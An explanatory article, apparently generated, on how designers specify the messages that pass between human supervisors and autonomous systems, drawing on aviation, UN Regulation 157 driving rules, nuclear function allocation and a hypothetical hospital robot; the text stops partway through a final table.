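# Human-automation exchanges: specifying what information and commands must pass between a supervisor and an autonomous system

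## Supervisory control and the exchanges it relies on

In supervisory control, a person (the supervisor) directs and monitors a machine that does the moment-to-moment control itself. Pilots work this way when the autopilot flies the aircraft, as do power station operators and now office workers who leave a mailbox to an AI agent (a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools). The supervisor's work consists of exchanges with the machine: sending instructions, limits and orders to stop, and receiving reports, warnings and questions. Designers therefore have to decide which messages must pass, when each one is due, and what the machine does if nobody answers.

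Supervisory control comes from human factors engineering, the discipline that fits technical systems to the people who run them. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a workshop at the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained the term by comparing it to managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions. The staff also condense detailed information into a summary the manager can use. A computer can play the same role between a person and a physical process.

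In the strict sense, supervisory control requires a computer that closes a control loop by sensing the results of its own actions and correcting them without waiting for anyone. The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information. A looser sense includes computers that only process data for display, or expand a command into detailed actions without checking the outcome. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that the supervisor may be unable to tell these two situations apart, because he or she always sees and acts through the computer. Without a window or a second instrument to consult, the supervisor does not know what the computer's messages leave out.

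Supervisory control comes in two patterns. In the first, the machine runs continuously and the person steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger hurrying towards the closing doors and presses the button that reopens them. In the second, the machine takes an instruction, carries it out, reports the result and waits. This suits a vehicle on the seabed or in space, at the end of a slow link, because the vehicle makes fast corrections on board. The delay lengthens the gap between instructions but doesn't make the vehicle's movements unstable. The first pattern depends heavily on alarms, since the machine can do damage while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. In the second, the weak point is the report, because the supervisor bases the next instruction on it.

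### The supervisor's five roles

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, divided the supervisor's work into five roles. The supervisor first plans what the machine should do and when it should stop. The supervisor then teaches the machine the plan, which once meant setting a controller and may now mean writing a prompt. While the machine works, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments. If something goes wrong, the supervisor intervenes, interrupting automatic control to halt a task, start a different one or take emergency action by hand. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from the run to plan the next one better.

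Sheridan and Hennessy arranged these roles in loops that run at different speeds. In the fastest, the supervisor monitors and adjusts within moments. In a slower loop, the supervisor intervenes and then returns to teaching. In the slowest, what the supervisor learns feeds into planning. An exchange that suits one loop may be useless in another. For example, a pressure reading every second helps someone monitor a boiler but is no use for planning next month's production.

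A later version of Sheridan's list, in a document of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), has six entries, with diagnosing added between monitoring and intervening. The machine must therefore send the history behind a problem as well as an alarm, because the supervisor needs that history to diagnose it. Sheridan and Hennessy had already proposed that the computer keep a record of its operation, so that operators could ask what happened when, and could run its internal model forward to see the effect of a given step.

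Machines fill some of these roles. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards when conditions became extreme. Operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures on their own. This division creates further exchanges, because operators need to know about an automatic action before they can follow it up.

Sheridan devised the five roles for earlier machinery, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) applied them to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argued that the emphasis has to shift towards the beginning and end of the cycle. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She gains nothing by delegating if she reviews every item, but if she only checks overall patterns from time to time, she may notice harm after it is done.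 They propose that she set rules, constraints and values beforehand, along with escalation conditions, which specify when the agent must hand a decision to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises these terms.

Baum and colleagues also identify where the analogy with staff fails. A manager can ask an employee whether he understands why a matter is important, and can correct him in conversation. The employee has already learned much of this from training and from working in the organisation. An AI agent has no such background, and a conversation with it doesn't guarantee that its later behaviour will change. On this view, the exchanges must include explicitly what an organisation would otherwise pass on by habit, so the written specification is more important for AI agents than for human subordinates, and probably longer.

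### What passes in each direction

In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army study of air defence, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) drew the human and the machine on opposite sides of a vertical line, with information crossing it both ways. The supervisor sends the machine five kinds of message: goals, limits, approvals, vetoes and stops. Goals state what the machine should achieve, and limits state what it must stay within. Both usually go out before the work begins and stay in force throughout. An approval or a veto applies to a single action that the machine has proposed or announced. A stop needs no earlier message and has to work whatever the machine is doing, so designers tend to give it its own control.

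An escalation condition is unusual in this group. The supervisor sends it to the system, as she would a limit, but it determines what the system must send back to her. A supervisor who tells an agent to refer any message from a journalist to her has set in advance when the agent must ask her what to do. Much of the work of specifying exchanges is writing such conditions.

The autonomous system sends its supervisor status, intention, alarms, questions and handover demands. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a minimum for the first three in its 2003 design standard. According to the standard's chapter *Automation*, an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, report any failure or degradation, and warn a user who manually selects a potentially unsafe mode. A question differs from an alarm in that the system needs an answer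 before it can settle something, and a handover demand requires the person to take over the work.

A mode is a setting of the automation that changes how it behaves and what a given command does. For example, cars with automated lane keeping steer and control their own speed on motorways. When the system is off, the brake pedal slows a car that the driver is already steering. When the system is on and the driver brakes harder than it does without holding the wheel, the car slows and the system stays active, but braking also triggers a demand that the driver take over. A driver who has lost track of the mode will misjudge what the pedal has done.

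Feedback is information that tells the supervisor what the system and its surroundings are doing. The FAA's chapter describes automation with poor feedback as silent, and warns that its behaviour may surprise users. Feedback should sustain situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined, in the version Hawley and colleagues quote, as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. A status display helps with perception. Projection is harder to support, and a supervisor who knows a machine's position and speed must still guess its next move unless the machine also states its intentions.

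Acknowledgements run in both directions, and designers easily forget them. A supervisor who orders a stop and sees no change cannot tell whether the order was lost, the machine is still slowing down, or the machine has failed. The FAA's chapter calls for brief and unambiguous responses to commands. It helps to separate an acknowledgement that a command was received from a report of its effect, such as a valve having closed. A supervisor's acknowledgement can also be ambiguous, since silencing an alarm is weak evidence that the person has understood it.

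A system can send its supervisor too many messages. Sheridan and Hennessy's ideal system supplies all the information appropriate to a particular decision, "but no more", in the most understandable form, and draws attention to conditions that may need it. The FAA's chapter adds that an interruption during heavy workload uses up attention that a person needs for the fault they are already handling. It therefore suggests holding back certain cockpit messages during take-off and landing.

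### Consent and exception

A system can act by consent, where it needs approval before each action, or by exception, where it goes ahead unless someone vetoes the action in time. These are adjacent levels on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at the next it allows a restricted time for a veto. An AI agent that asks permission before it deletes a file is acting by consent.

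Consent and exception differ in what happens when the supervisor does not respond. If a message gets lost or the supervisor is busy, consent delays the action, while exception lets it proceed without review. The choice therefore depends on whether a wrong action or a late one would be worse in the case at hand. Exception also has stricter timing requirements, because the supervisor must receive the notice, see it, understand it and decide, and any objection must reach the system before the action starts. The same steps take just as long under consent, but they only delay the action.

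Air defence shows why designers accept the risk. In both Gulf wars, the US Army's Patriot missile system engaged incoming ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while an operator watched, an arrangement close to pure management by exception. Hawley and colleagues judged automation unavoidable because the threats approach so fast. They credited Patriot with successful engagements but also recorded an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attributed to misclassified radar tracks. A veto offers little protection against such errors, because an operator whose screen shows a friendly aircraft as a hostile missile has no reason to object.

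Carmakers work with a milder version of the same contrast. The international rules on driver assistance, as published in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, distinguish "driver-confirmed" from "system-initiated" manoeuvres. According to the rules, neither kind may fully comply with every country's traffic law, and the driver's continued involvement is expected to make up the difference. The rules also include a warning that the better the system performs, the more the driver is likely to trust it and the less he or she is likely to supervise it. This matters most in management by exception, where a driver who has stopped paying attention gives the same signal as one who agrees.

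### Writing an exchange down

A full specification of an exchange has seven fields. The first four are the message's content, sender, receiver, and trigger (the condition that causes it to be sent). The other three are the deadline (how long the receiver has), the acknowledgement (what counts as proof that the message got through), and the default on silence (what the system does if that proof never comes). Designers usually have the first four in mind from the start, but unfinished specifications tend to have gaps in the last three.

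Road vehicle law contains an unusually complete example. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Once the driver switches the system on, it drives at speeds up to 130 km/h, and the driver may attend to other things. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a takeover demand, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

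| Field | The takeover demand in Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| Content | An instruction to take manual control, with a picture of hands and a steering control. A light and a sound or vibration accompany it. |
| Sender | The automated lane keeping system. |
| Receiver | The driver, whose presence and availability the system monitors. |
| Trigger | A planned event such as a motorway exit; an unplanned one such as roadworks or missing lane markings; a system failure; a driver who leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the belt or seems unavailable; a driver's input to the brake, accelerator or indicator beyond a set threshold. |
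| Deadline | The demand escalates after 4 seconds at the latest, with vibration unless the car is at a standstill. The car starts its own stopping manoeuvre after 10 seconds at the earliest, or immediately in a severe failure. |
| Acknowledgement | From the driver: switching the system off by its own control, overriding it while holding the wheel, or taking the wheel while visibly attentive. From the car: the light for the active mode goes out, with a sound if the demand had none. |
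| Default on silence | A "minimum risk manoeuvre": the car slows to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, with hazard lights on, and does not move off again without manual input. |

The acknowledgement is the most carefully drafted part, because the regulation requires evidence that the driver is ready to drive, rather than just a button press. Touching the wheel is not enough, since a startled or half-asleep driver might do that. The system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting a gaze directed at the road ahead or the mirrors. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel does not end the demand either.

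The ten seconds are a floor. They guarantee the driver a minimum time to respond, and a manufacturer may allow longer. For a planned event the ceiling comes from the road, because the car must be able to stand still before the event even if the driver never answers. The distance this takes is

d = vT + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, T the waiting time and a the deceleration. The United Nations text sets T at no less than 10 seconds and tells manufacturers to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h the car covers about 361 metres while it waits and another 163 while it brakes. If it holds its speed until the manoeuvre starts, it has to raise the demand at least 520 metres or so before the exit. At 60 km/h about 200 metres will do.

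This calculation does not cover unplanned events. A car approved for 130 km/h needs forward sensors that reach at least 150 metres, a distance it covers in little more than four seconds. It cannot rely on the driver's response to avoid hitting an obstacle that the sensors have only just detected. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving throughout the demand and to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself. A supervisor can be given a long deadline only if the machine can keep doing the job while it waits. In a severe failure the machine may be unable to do so, and the ten-second guarantee no longer applies.

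One exchange can also trigger another. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a distinct warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue the takeover demand. If both periods run in full, a driver who falls asleep could travel for 45 seconds before the demand begins and at least ten more before the car starts to stop, a distance of about two kilometres at top speed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the system drives in the meantime, which the seven fields do not cover.

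The car must also log each takeover demand, with one of eight reasons and a time accurate to within a second, and the start of any minimum risk manoeuvre. It does not have to log the escalation at four seconds. An investigator could tell from the compulsory entries that a demand went unanswered, but would need other data to find out when the seat or wheel began to vibrate.

These timings are from the regulation's 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. *UN R157* (2022), from GlobalAutoRegs' online register of vehicle rules, lists four later supplements on matters such as data flags, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. None of their descriptions mentions a change to the takeover timings. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties that apply the regulation.

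In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) summarises a further supplement that would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 where an authority has approved them under the new rules. The new rules keep the takeover demand for some vehicles. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security firm AUTOCRYPT, they separate systems that rely on a person to resume control from systems that do not. In the first group, the car must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe state if the person does not respond.

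### Twelve robots and a parked bed

Regulation 157 deals with one driver and one car, and its default of stopping with the hazard lights on is usually tolerable because it is safer than letting the car continue with nobody driving. Many systems lack these advantages. Sheridan and Hennessy stressed that a single supervisor may serve many machines at once, through a computer that sends instructions to each of them.

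In a hypothetical hospital, one supervisor at a desk oversees twelve robots that deliver medicines, meals and linen. One robot comes upon a bed parked at an angle in a corridor. Its sensors measure the gap as slightly wider than the robot, but the difference is smaller than their margin of error, so the robot may or may not be able to pass.

A delivery robot that finds a bed partly blocking a corridor could send its supervisor several kinds of message. It could raise an alarm that the corridor is blocked, though the alarm may be false. It could ask permission to try the gap (management by consent), or announce that it will try in thirty seconds unless the supervisor objects (management by exception). It could also turn round, take a longer route and report the detour afterwards. If it asks permission, the supervisor needs information to judge by, such as a camera picture, the estimated width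 of the gap with its error, or perhaps only the fact that the load is a chilled medicine already running late. The robot might do better to contact a nurse ten metres away, who could move the bed.

It is also hard to choose what the robot should do if the supervisor doesn't reply. A robot that stands still beside a parked bed narrows the corridor further and may obstruct a patient on the way to surgery, so waiting is not necessarily the cautious choice. Whether the robot should ask at all could also depend on the other eleven robots, because a question that is reasonable on its own may overload the supervisor when three others are waiting.

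The seven fields help a designer write down an exchange that somebody has already thought of, but not find a new one or notice that one is missing. A designer could complete the form perfectly for the blocked corridor and never consider what happens when the supervisor sends a robot into a ward that has just closed. *Requirements Analysis for Human System Information Exchange* (Clare, 1993) treated the transfer of information between human and machine as a matter for requirements in its own right, with air traffic control as the setting. Researchers have since looked for those requirements from different starting points: the division of tasks between person and machine, the decisions the supervisor has to make and the knowledge they require, the points at which each party depends on the other, the ways harm could occur, or a formal model of the machine and a proof that its display shows enough.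 These starting points may produce different messages for the robot and the bed, so a designer has to decide which to use to derive the list of exchanges.

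## Deriving the exchanges from who does what

Function allocation is deciding which tasks the human does and which the machine does. Designers can start there because every useful message has a producer and a user. Once they have divided the tasks, they can identify the exchanges by finding each place where one party's work depends on something the other knows or decides. They can also leave out information that the other party doesn't use, since it would only take up attention. The method also works early in a project. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, advised designers to divide the work before they create technologies and interfaces, while they can still weigh the main trade-offs.

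The oldest way to divide the work is to compare abilities. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as repeating a routine or doing many things at once. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1983 refinement for nuclear plants. Analysts place each function on a chart by how well a human and a machine would perform it. If one would perform it unacceptably badly, it goes to the other. If both would, the designers should reconsider the function itself. If the two would perform it about equally well, the designers can decide based on cost and workers' preferences.

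Many designers compare the abilities of humans and machines, assign each task to one or the other, and stop there. Joe and colleagues complained that most allocation methods judge humans and machines individually and leave out communication, monitoring and feedback. The exchanges may follow from how the tasks are divided, but someone still has to work them out.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation includes exchanges between the person and the computer. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale's ten levels run from a person who does everything except the final execution to a computer that decides for itself whether to act. The table adds the message that each level requires and the effect of silence.

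| Level | Division of work | Message required | If the human does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the job up to the point of execution | A complete instruction | Nothing happens |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | A list of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | The computer also recommends one | A list with a recommendation | Nothing happens |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take | One proposal | Nothing happens |
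| 5 | The computer acts if the human approves | A proposal, then an approval | The computer does not act |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the human stops it | An advance notice, then perhaps a veto | The computer acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job | A report every time | The computer has already acted |
| 8 | The same | A report if the human asks | The human hears nothing |
| 9 | The same | A report if the computer sees a need | The computer decides whether to report |
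| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job | A report if the computer sees a need | The computer decides whether to act and whether to report |

The middle levels of the scale are rules about messages. Levels 5 and 6 are management by consent and by exception, and at level 7 the computer reports only after it has acted. The computer does the same work at levels 7 to 9. The only difference is who decides whether it reports, which is the designer at level 7, the human at level 8, and the computer at level 9. At level 9, a supervisor who has heard nothing cannot tell whether nothing happened or the computer judged its actions not worth reporting.

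The scale still lacks detail as a specification. Level 6 requires notice in "plenty" of time but sets no deadline, and none of the levels covers acknowledgements or what a report should contain. A single level also rarely fits everything a machine does. The hospital robot from the previous section might drive along empty corridors at level 7 and squeeze past beds at level 5.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with that last problem by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An exchange is needed wherever the performer changes from one stage to the next. If the robot measures the gap beside the bed and the supervisor interprets the result, the robot must send its measurements. If the robot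 also interprets them, it sends an assessment, such as "probably passable", and the supervisor may never see the numbers behind it. If the supervisor then decides and the robot drives, the supervisor must send back a decision. If each stage is given wholly to one party, there are sixteen ways to divide the work, with between zero and three handovers.

### Dividing the work creates more work

Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Feigh and Pritchett made this more precise by separating taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is what the job itself requires, such as holding an aircraft's speed. Teamwork is what the parties must do to coordinate, and it exists only because the designers divided the taskwork. An allocation is therefore sound only if each party can handle its combined taskwork and teamwork.

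Pritchett, Kim and Feigh's *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) turned this argument into a computer simulation. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's final report on a NASA project at Georgia Tech that ended in 2010, describes how the simulation works. The modeller first breaks the work into small actions and lists the "resources" that each action reads and those it changes. A resource is any aspect of the situation that has a value, such as airspeed. The modeller then specifies which party performs each action and which is responsible for its outcome, and gives the action a duration and a rule for when it is next due.

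Airspeed control shows how an exchange arises. A pilot who controls speed by hand performs one action on one resource. An autopilot that takes over corrects the speed fifty times a second, but it needs a target. The model therefore gains a second resource, the target airspeed, and a second action, in which the pilot spends two seconds updating the target once a minute or after a call from air traffic control. Both are needed only because the pilot chooses the speed and the autopilot holds it.

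When the simulation runs, a queue orders the actions by due time. The simulated pilot can handle only so many at once. Beyond that limit, less important actions wait or get interrupted, so the designer can see when an allocation would imply more messages than a person can handle.

### Four ways to fly into Los Angeles

The Georgia Tech team used the simulation to compare four allocations for a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. In the highly automated version, which no airline had yet put into service, air traffic control sends its instructions by data link straight to the flight computer. In the mostly automated version, the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer. In the mixed version, the computer steers along the route while the pilot sets targets for altitude and speed. In the mostly manual version, the pilot also sets the heading, and the autopilot only holds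 the targets.

These allocations call for different exchanges. In the highly automated version, the pilot has to confirm that the computer received the right data. If the pilot takes the call instead, the pilot no longer has to make that check but must enter the instruction. In the mostly manual version, the pilot turns dials and presses buttons to pass on each new target, and no longer checks whether the computer is following the waypoints.

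The team simulated 360 flights, including normal descents, late permission to descend, unexpected changes of route and unexpected tailwinds. The simulated pilots ranged from one who reacted only to immediate needs to one who planned ahead, and the team varied how many actions a pilot could handle at once. In *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) proposed eight kinds of measure for such comparisons: workload, predictability, mismatches between responsibility and authority, coherence of the roles, interruptions, use of the automation outside its limits, room for people to adapt, and mission performance. The table gives some of the results Johnson reported.

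| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight, with no effective workload limit | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions assigned entirely to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions to checklists and briefings per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
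| Seconds more than 400 feet off the planned descent, after late permission to descend | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

The mixed allocation gave the pilot the most to do, because it combined the data entry of manual flying with the monitoring of automatic flying. Automating half of a job whose parts are closely connected may therefore increase the number of exchanges. Automation mostly replaced entering commands with checking the computer, and the highly automated and mostly manual versions did not differ statistically significantly in the number of actions or the time those actions took.

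No allocation was best on every measure. The two automated versions did better in a tailwind, because the computer adjusted continuously while the pilot adjusted at intervals. After late permission to descend, they strayed further from the planned descent and broke more altitude restrictions. This was because the flight computer had a preset maximum rate of descent, although a steeper descent was physically possible, and the team assumed that the pilot would not notice this limit. The missing exchange is a warning that the restriction ahead requires a faster descent than the computer will command.

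That assumption also limits what we can conclude from the numbers. The pilots were software, and the modellers decided what they would overlook. The modellers also gave most monitoring a low priority, so it is unsurprising that overloaded pilots dropped monitoring first. The simulation is better evidence about which exchanges an allocation creates, and roughly how many, than about how well real pilots would cope with them.

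### Acting and answering for the result

A mismatch between responsibility and authority arises when one party performs a function and another must answer for the outcome. Under the highly automated allocation, the computer managed the vertical profile, the waypoints and communication with air traffic control, while the pilot remained responsible for all three. These mismatches created monitoring work for the pilot, who had to confirm the target altitude, check the active waypoint and verify the data link. The pilot makes these checks, which the aircraft does not need in order to fly, because anyone who must answer for a result needs to know how it is being produced.

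The list of exchanges depends on who counts as responsible, which is partly a legal question. Johnson treated a certified autopilot as responsible for holding heading, airspeed and vertical speed. If the pilot were responsible for these as well, every allocation would gain three mismatches, including the mostly manual one, which had none.

Information alone does not fix a mismatch between responsibility and authority. Johnson adopted the term "responsibility-authority double-bind", coined by the engineer David Woods in 1985, for the position of a person who can only accept or override what a machine does. A person who lacks the time or knowledge to check the machine has little real power to override it. The person responsible therefore needs reports early enough to act on them and a command that can still change the outcome.

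### The rules applied to a hospital corridor

The reasoning so far reduces to two rules. For any task t, let P(t) be the party that performs it and R(t) the party responsible for its result. Suppose task s produces an item of information x that task t uses.

- **Transfer rule:** if P(s) ≠ P(t), then x must pass from P(s) to P(t).
- **Monitoring rule:** if R(t) ≠ P(t), then information about the progress and result of t must reach R(t).

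The double-bind adds a counterpart to the monitoring rule, namely a command from R(t) that can stop or correct the task.

In the hypothetical hospital, the supervisor assigns deliveries, keeps the list of closed wards, decides whether the robot should try a gap it may not fit through, and is accountable for everything the robot does. The robot plans its route, drives and measures gaps, and nurses move beds. Applying the rules to these tasks gives the following list.

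| Item | From and to | Why it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Load, destination and latest delivery time | Supervisor to robot | The robot plans its route with them |
| Closed wards and corridors | Supervisor to robot | The robot plans its route with them |
| Width of the gap with its margin of error, camera picture, time left for the load | Robot to supervisor | The supervisor decides about the gap |
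| Decision to try the gap, wait or go round | Supervisor to robot | The robot carries it out |
| Request to move the bed | Supervisor to nurse | The nurse moves it |
| Confirmation that the bed has moved | Nurse to supervisor | The supervisor may change the decision |
| Position, route and expected arrival | Robot to supervisor | The supervisor answers for the delivery |
| Any contact with a bed, wall or person | Robot to supervisor | The supervisor answers for the driving |
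| Stop | Supervisor to robot | The supervisor must be able to intervene |

A designer thinking only about the parked bed would miss one message on the list, the supervisor's report of which wards are open. Route planning depends on this information and the robot does not produce it, so the transfer rule requires the supervisor to send it, and to send it again whenever a ward closes, including while a robot is on its way there.

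Now suppose the hospital lets the robot decide about narrow gaps. The supervisor no longer needs the measurements to make a decision but is still responsible for the result. Under the monitoring rule, the robot must therefore report what it did and why, which includes much of the same information it used to send with its request. To remove the exchange altogether, the hospital would also have to transfer the responsibility, perhaps to the manufacturer.

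The rules supply each exchange's content, sender and receiver, and often suggest a trigger, but they do not set deadlines or defaults. A designer can borrow a default for the gap from the ten-level scale, but the task list does not show which level is safer. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the work. If "deliver the meals" is listed as a single task for the robot, measuring the gap and deciding about it both happen inside that task, so the rules do not produce the question about the bed.

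### Calling a play

The division of work need not stay fixed. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that supervisors delegate to automation using a "playbook" like a sports team's. A play is a way of dividing and coordinating the work that both sides have agreed on beforehand. The supervisor calls a play by name and adds limits for the situation, which takes much less time than spelling out every step.

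The hospital might have an "urgent medicine" play, in which the robot may use the staff lifts and take detours without asking but must report any delay over two minutes. In a "night round" play, it might move slowly, avoid sleeping patients and save its questions for the end of the round. The supervisor could call "urgent medicine" and add "not through the children's ward". Each play has its own task list, so it also has its own list of exchanges.

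Plays also need their own exchanges. The supervisor must name the play and its limits, and the robot must confirm them or explain why it can't comply. The active play must stay visible, because it is a mode that the supervisor can lose track of. According to Johnson, the playbook improved the performance of human-machine teams when Miller and Parasuraman tried it, and agreeing the plays in advance lets people prepare for them. Johnson also cited their warning that, as a trade-off, shifting tasks during operation makes the work less predictable for the person. This favours a short playbook that people know well.

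### The dispute over levels

Critics argue that levels of automation specify who acts next but not how the two parties help each other, notice each other's mistakes or work on the same problem together. The transfer and monitoring rules have the same weakness because they assume that each task has a single performer. If the robot can judge the width of a gap and the supervisor can judge whether the bed is about to move, it is useful for them to share those judgments, but a list that assigns each task to one performer does not include that exchange.

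In 2018 a journal devoted a special issue to the argument. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarised the opening paper, in which the engineer David Kaber set out several criticisms: that designers should not use some of the levels, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they address the wrong design question. The criticism about responsibility is correct for exchanges. Level 7 requires a report after every action, but applying the monitoring rule also requires knowing who will be responsible for the action, which the scale does not specify.

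Some experimental evidence supports avoiding certain arrangements. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (*Ergonomics*, 1999) compared intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. Performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. More exchange between the two is therefore not always better, which also counts against the critics if they treat closer cooperation as an improvement in itself.

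Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, questioned whether levels of automation can predict how people will perform. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues had called for a research programme to supply the necessary data. Nearly 35 years later, another review found that allocation methods still assumed that analysts had large amounts of performance data, which they would have to adjust for each new design. Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed Kaber's willingness to consider other models, including ones based on teamwork and trust. Other contributors suggested analysing the whole network of people and machines, or using coactive design, which starts from how the parties depend on each other.

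This objection is serious for a designer who picks level 6 expecting a certain workload or error rate. It matters much less for one who uses level 6 as shorthand for "announce the action and allow a veto", because that rule doesn't depend on the data. Designers can reasonably use the levels to record a decision about exchanges, but the levels are a poor substitute for the analysis needed to make it.

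### Reactors that cool themselves

Regulators still rely on function allocation, and its methods have changed slowly. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the literature for signs that the agency should update its guidance. The current guidance dates from 2012, but its main technical basis for allocation is a report from 1983. Many of the methods published since then were qualitative and descriptive. The review proposed simulators and large language models for future work.

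They also doubted that designers can keep assigning each task to either a human or a machine. A computerised procedure system, for example, may gather and evaluate plant data while an operator oversees the system. Adaptive automation changes the division of work as conditions change. Dickerson and colleagues cited an earlier evaluation that found the NRC's guidance insufficient on what should trigger a change and how operators' roles shift when it happens. The guidance gives little help with the message an operator should receive when the job changes.

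New reactor designs add performers that are neither human nor computer. Some rely on gravity or natural circulation to carry heat away, and a draft NRC rule introduced in October 2024 would require applicants to allocate safety functions to such passive features as well as to people and automation. Dickerson and colleagues pointed out that a bypass valve left closed after maintenance could impair natural circulation even if everyone operated the plant correctly. The operators may have no task in the cooling, in which case the transfer rule gives them no input. But they are responsible for the reactor's safety, so the monitoring rule requires that they receive information about the cooling. Natural circulation produces no signal about its own state, so the designers must add an instrument. To choose it, they need to know what an operator would have to understand to recognise that the cooling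 had failed.

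## Deriving the exchanges from what the supervisor needs to know

The monitoring rule does not specify which information the person responsible for a task must receive. For a reactor that cools itself, that information could be a temperature, a flow rate, the position of a bypass valve, or all three. To work out what is needed, designers can list the supervisor's goals, the decisions under each goal, and the information each decision requires. Any of that information the supervisor cannot see directly has to arrive in a message.

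This approach also makes the list less dependent on current equipment. An air traffic controller has to keep aircraft apart whether their positions come from radar, paper strips or a pilot's voice on the radio. A list of what the controller needs to know still applies when the equipment is replaced, and it may include things that no existing instrument measures.

### Goal-directed task analysis

Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness is widely used by designers of supervisory systems, developed a method for listing what a supervisor needs to know. *Determining SA Requirements* describes this method, goal-directed task analysis, in which the analyst identifies the goals of the job, the decisions needed to achieve them, and the information needed to decide well. In *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, Endsley and Rodgers (1994) applied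 it to controllers who handle aircraft between airports.

Endsley and Rodgers began by turning an existing list of controllers' tasks into diagrams, then interviewed eight controllers who were teaching at the FAA's academy. Each controller first watched a re-creation of one or two real incidents as a memory aid, then spent an hour and a half explaining the goals, decisions and information behind at least one major task. In a second session, each corrected the breakdown from the first. Because experts tend to generalise when describing their work, the researchers also compared the breakdowns with seven half-hour recordings of simulated control work. Finally, all eight controllers reviewed the complete draft.

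The resulting hierarchy has flight safety at the top and three main goals below it: avoiding conflicts, providing flight service and handling disturbances. Each branch ends in questions the controller must answer. One, under "assess aircraft separation", is whether the vertical separation between two aircraft meets the limit. To answer it, the controller needs the projected distance between them along their routes, which depends on their present altitudes, the accuracy of those readings, their assigned altitudes and how fast they are climbing or descending.

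Endsley and Rodgers sorted the information into the three levels of situation awareness: perception (such as an aircraft's altitude), comprehension (such as the difference between the actual separation and the limit), and projection (such as the separation a few minutes from now). They cited an earlier study in which 14% of controllers' errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display, while 47% involved using the displayed data inappropriately. Controllers thus had more trouble working out what the data meant than seeing them, so putting every reading on the screen may not address the larger problem.

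The list also includes acknowledgements, because the controller needs to know whether the right aircraft received a clearance and whether the pilot repeated it correctly. In the same study of errors, a fifth of the cases involved problems with these repetitions.

Taking over from a colleague is a separate goal in the hierarchy, with its own information requirements. Endsley and Rodgers described a near-collision between two airliners that shows why. The controller had noticed the potential conflict but became preoccupied with other tasks and did not tell the controller who took over about it. One pilot avoided the collision at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured 24 people.

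### One decision in the hospital

The same steps work for the supervisor of the twelve hospital robots. One of the supervisor's goals is to deliver each load on time without interfering with patients' care. To meet that goal when a bed partly blocks a corridor, the supervisor has to decide whether the robot should try the gap, wait or go round.

Suppose the robot is 70 cm wide and measures the gap as 72 cm, with an error of up to 3 cm either way. It carries chilled medicine that must arrive within 12 minutes. The direct route would take another 4 minutes and the detour 9.

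| Question | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the robot fit? | The gap is 72 cm, give or take 3 cm | The 2 cm of clearance is smaller than the error | The robot may touch the bed or get stuck |
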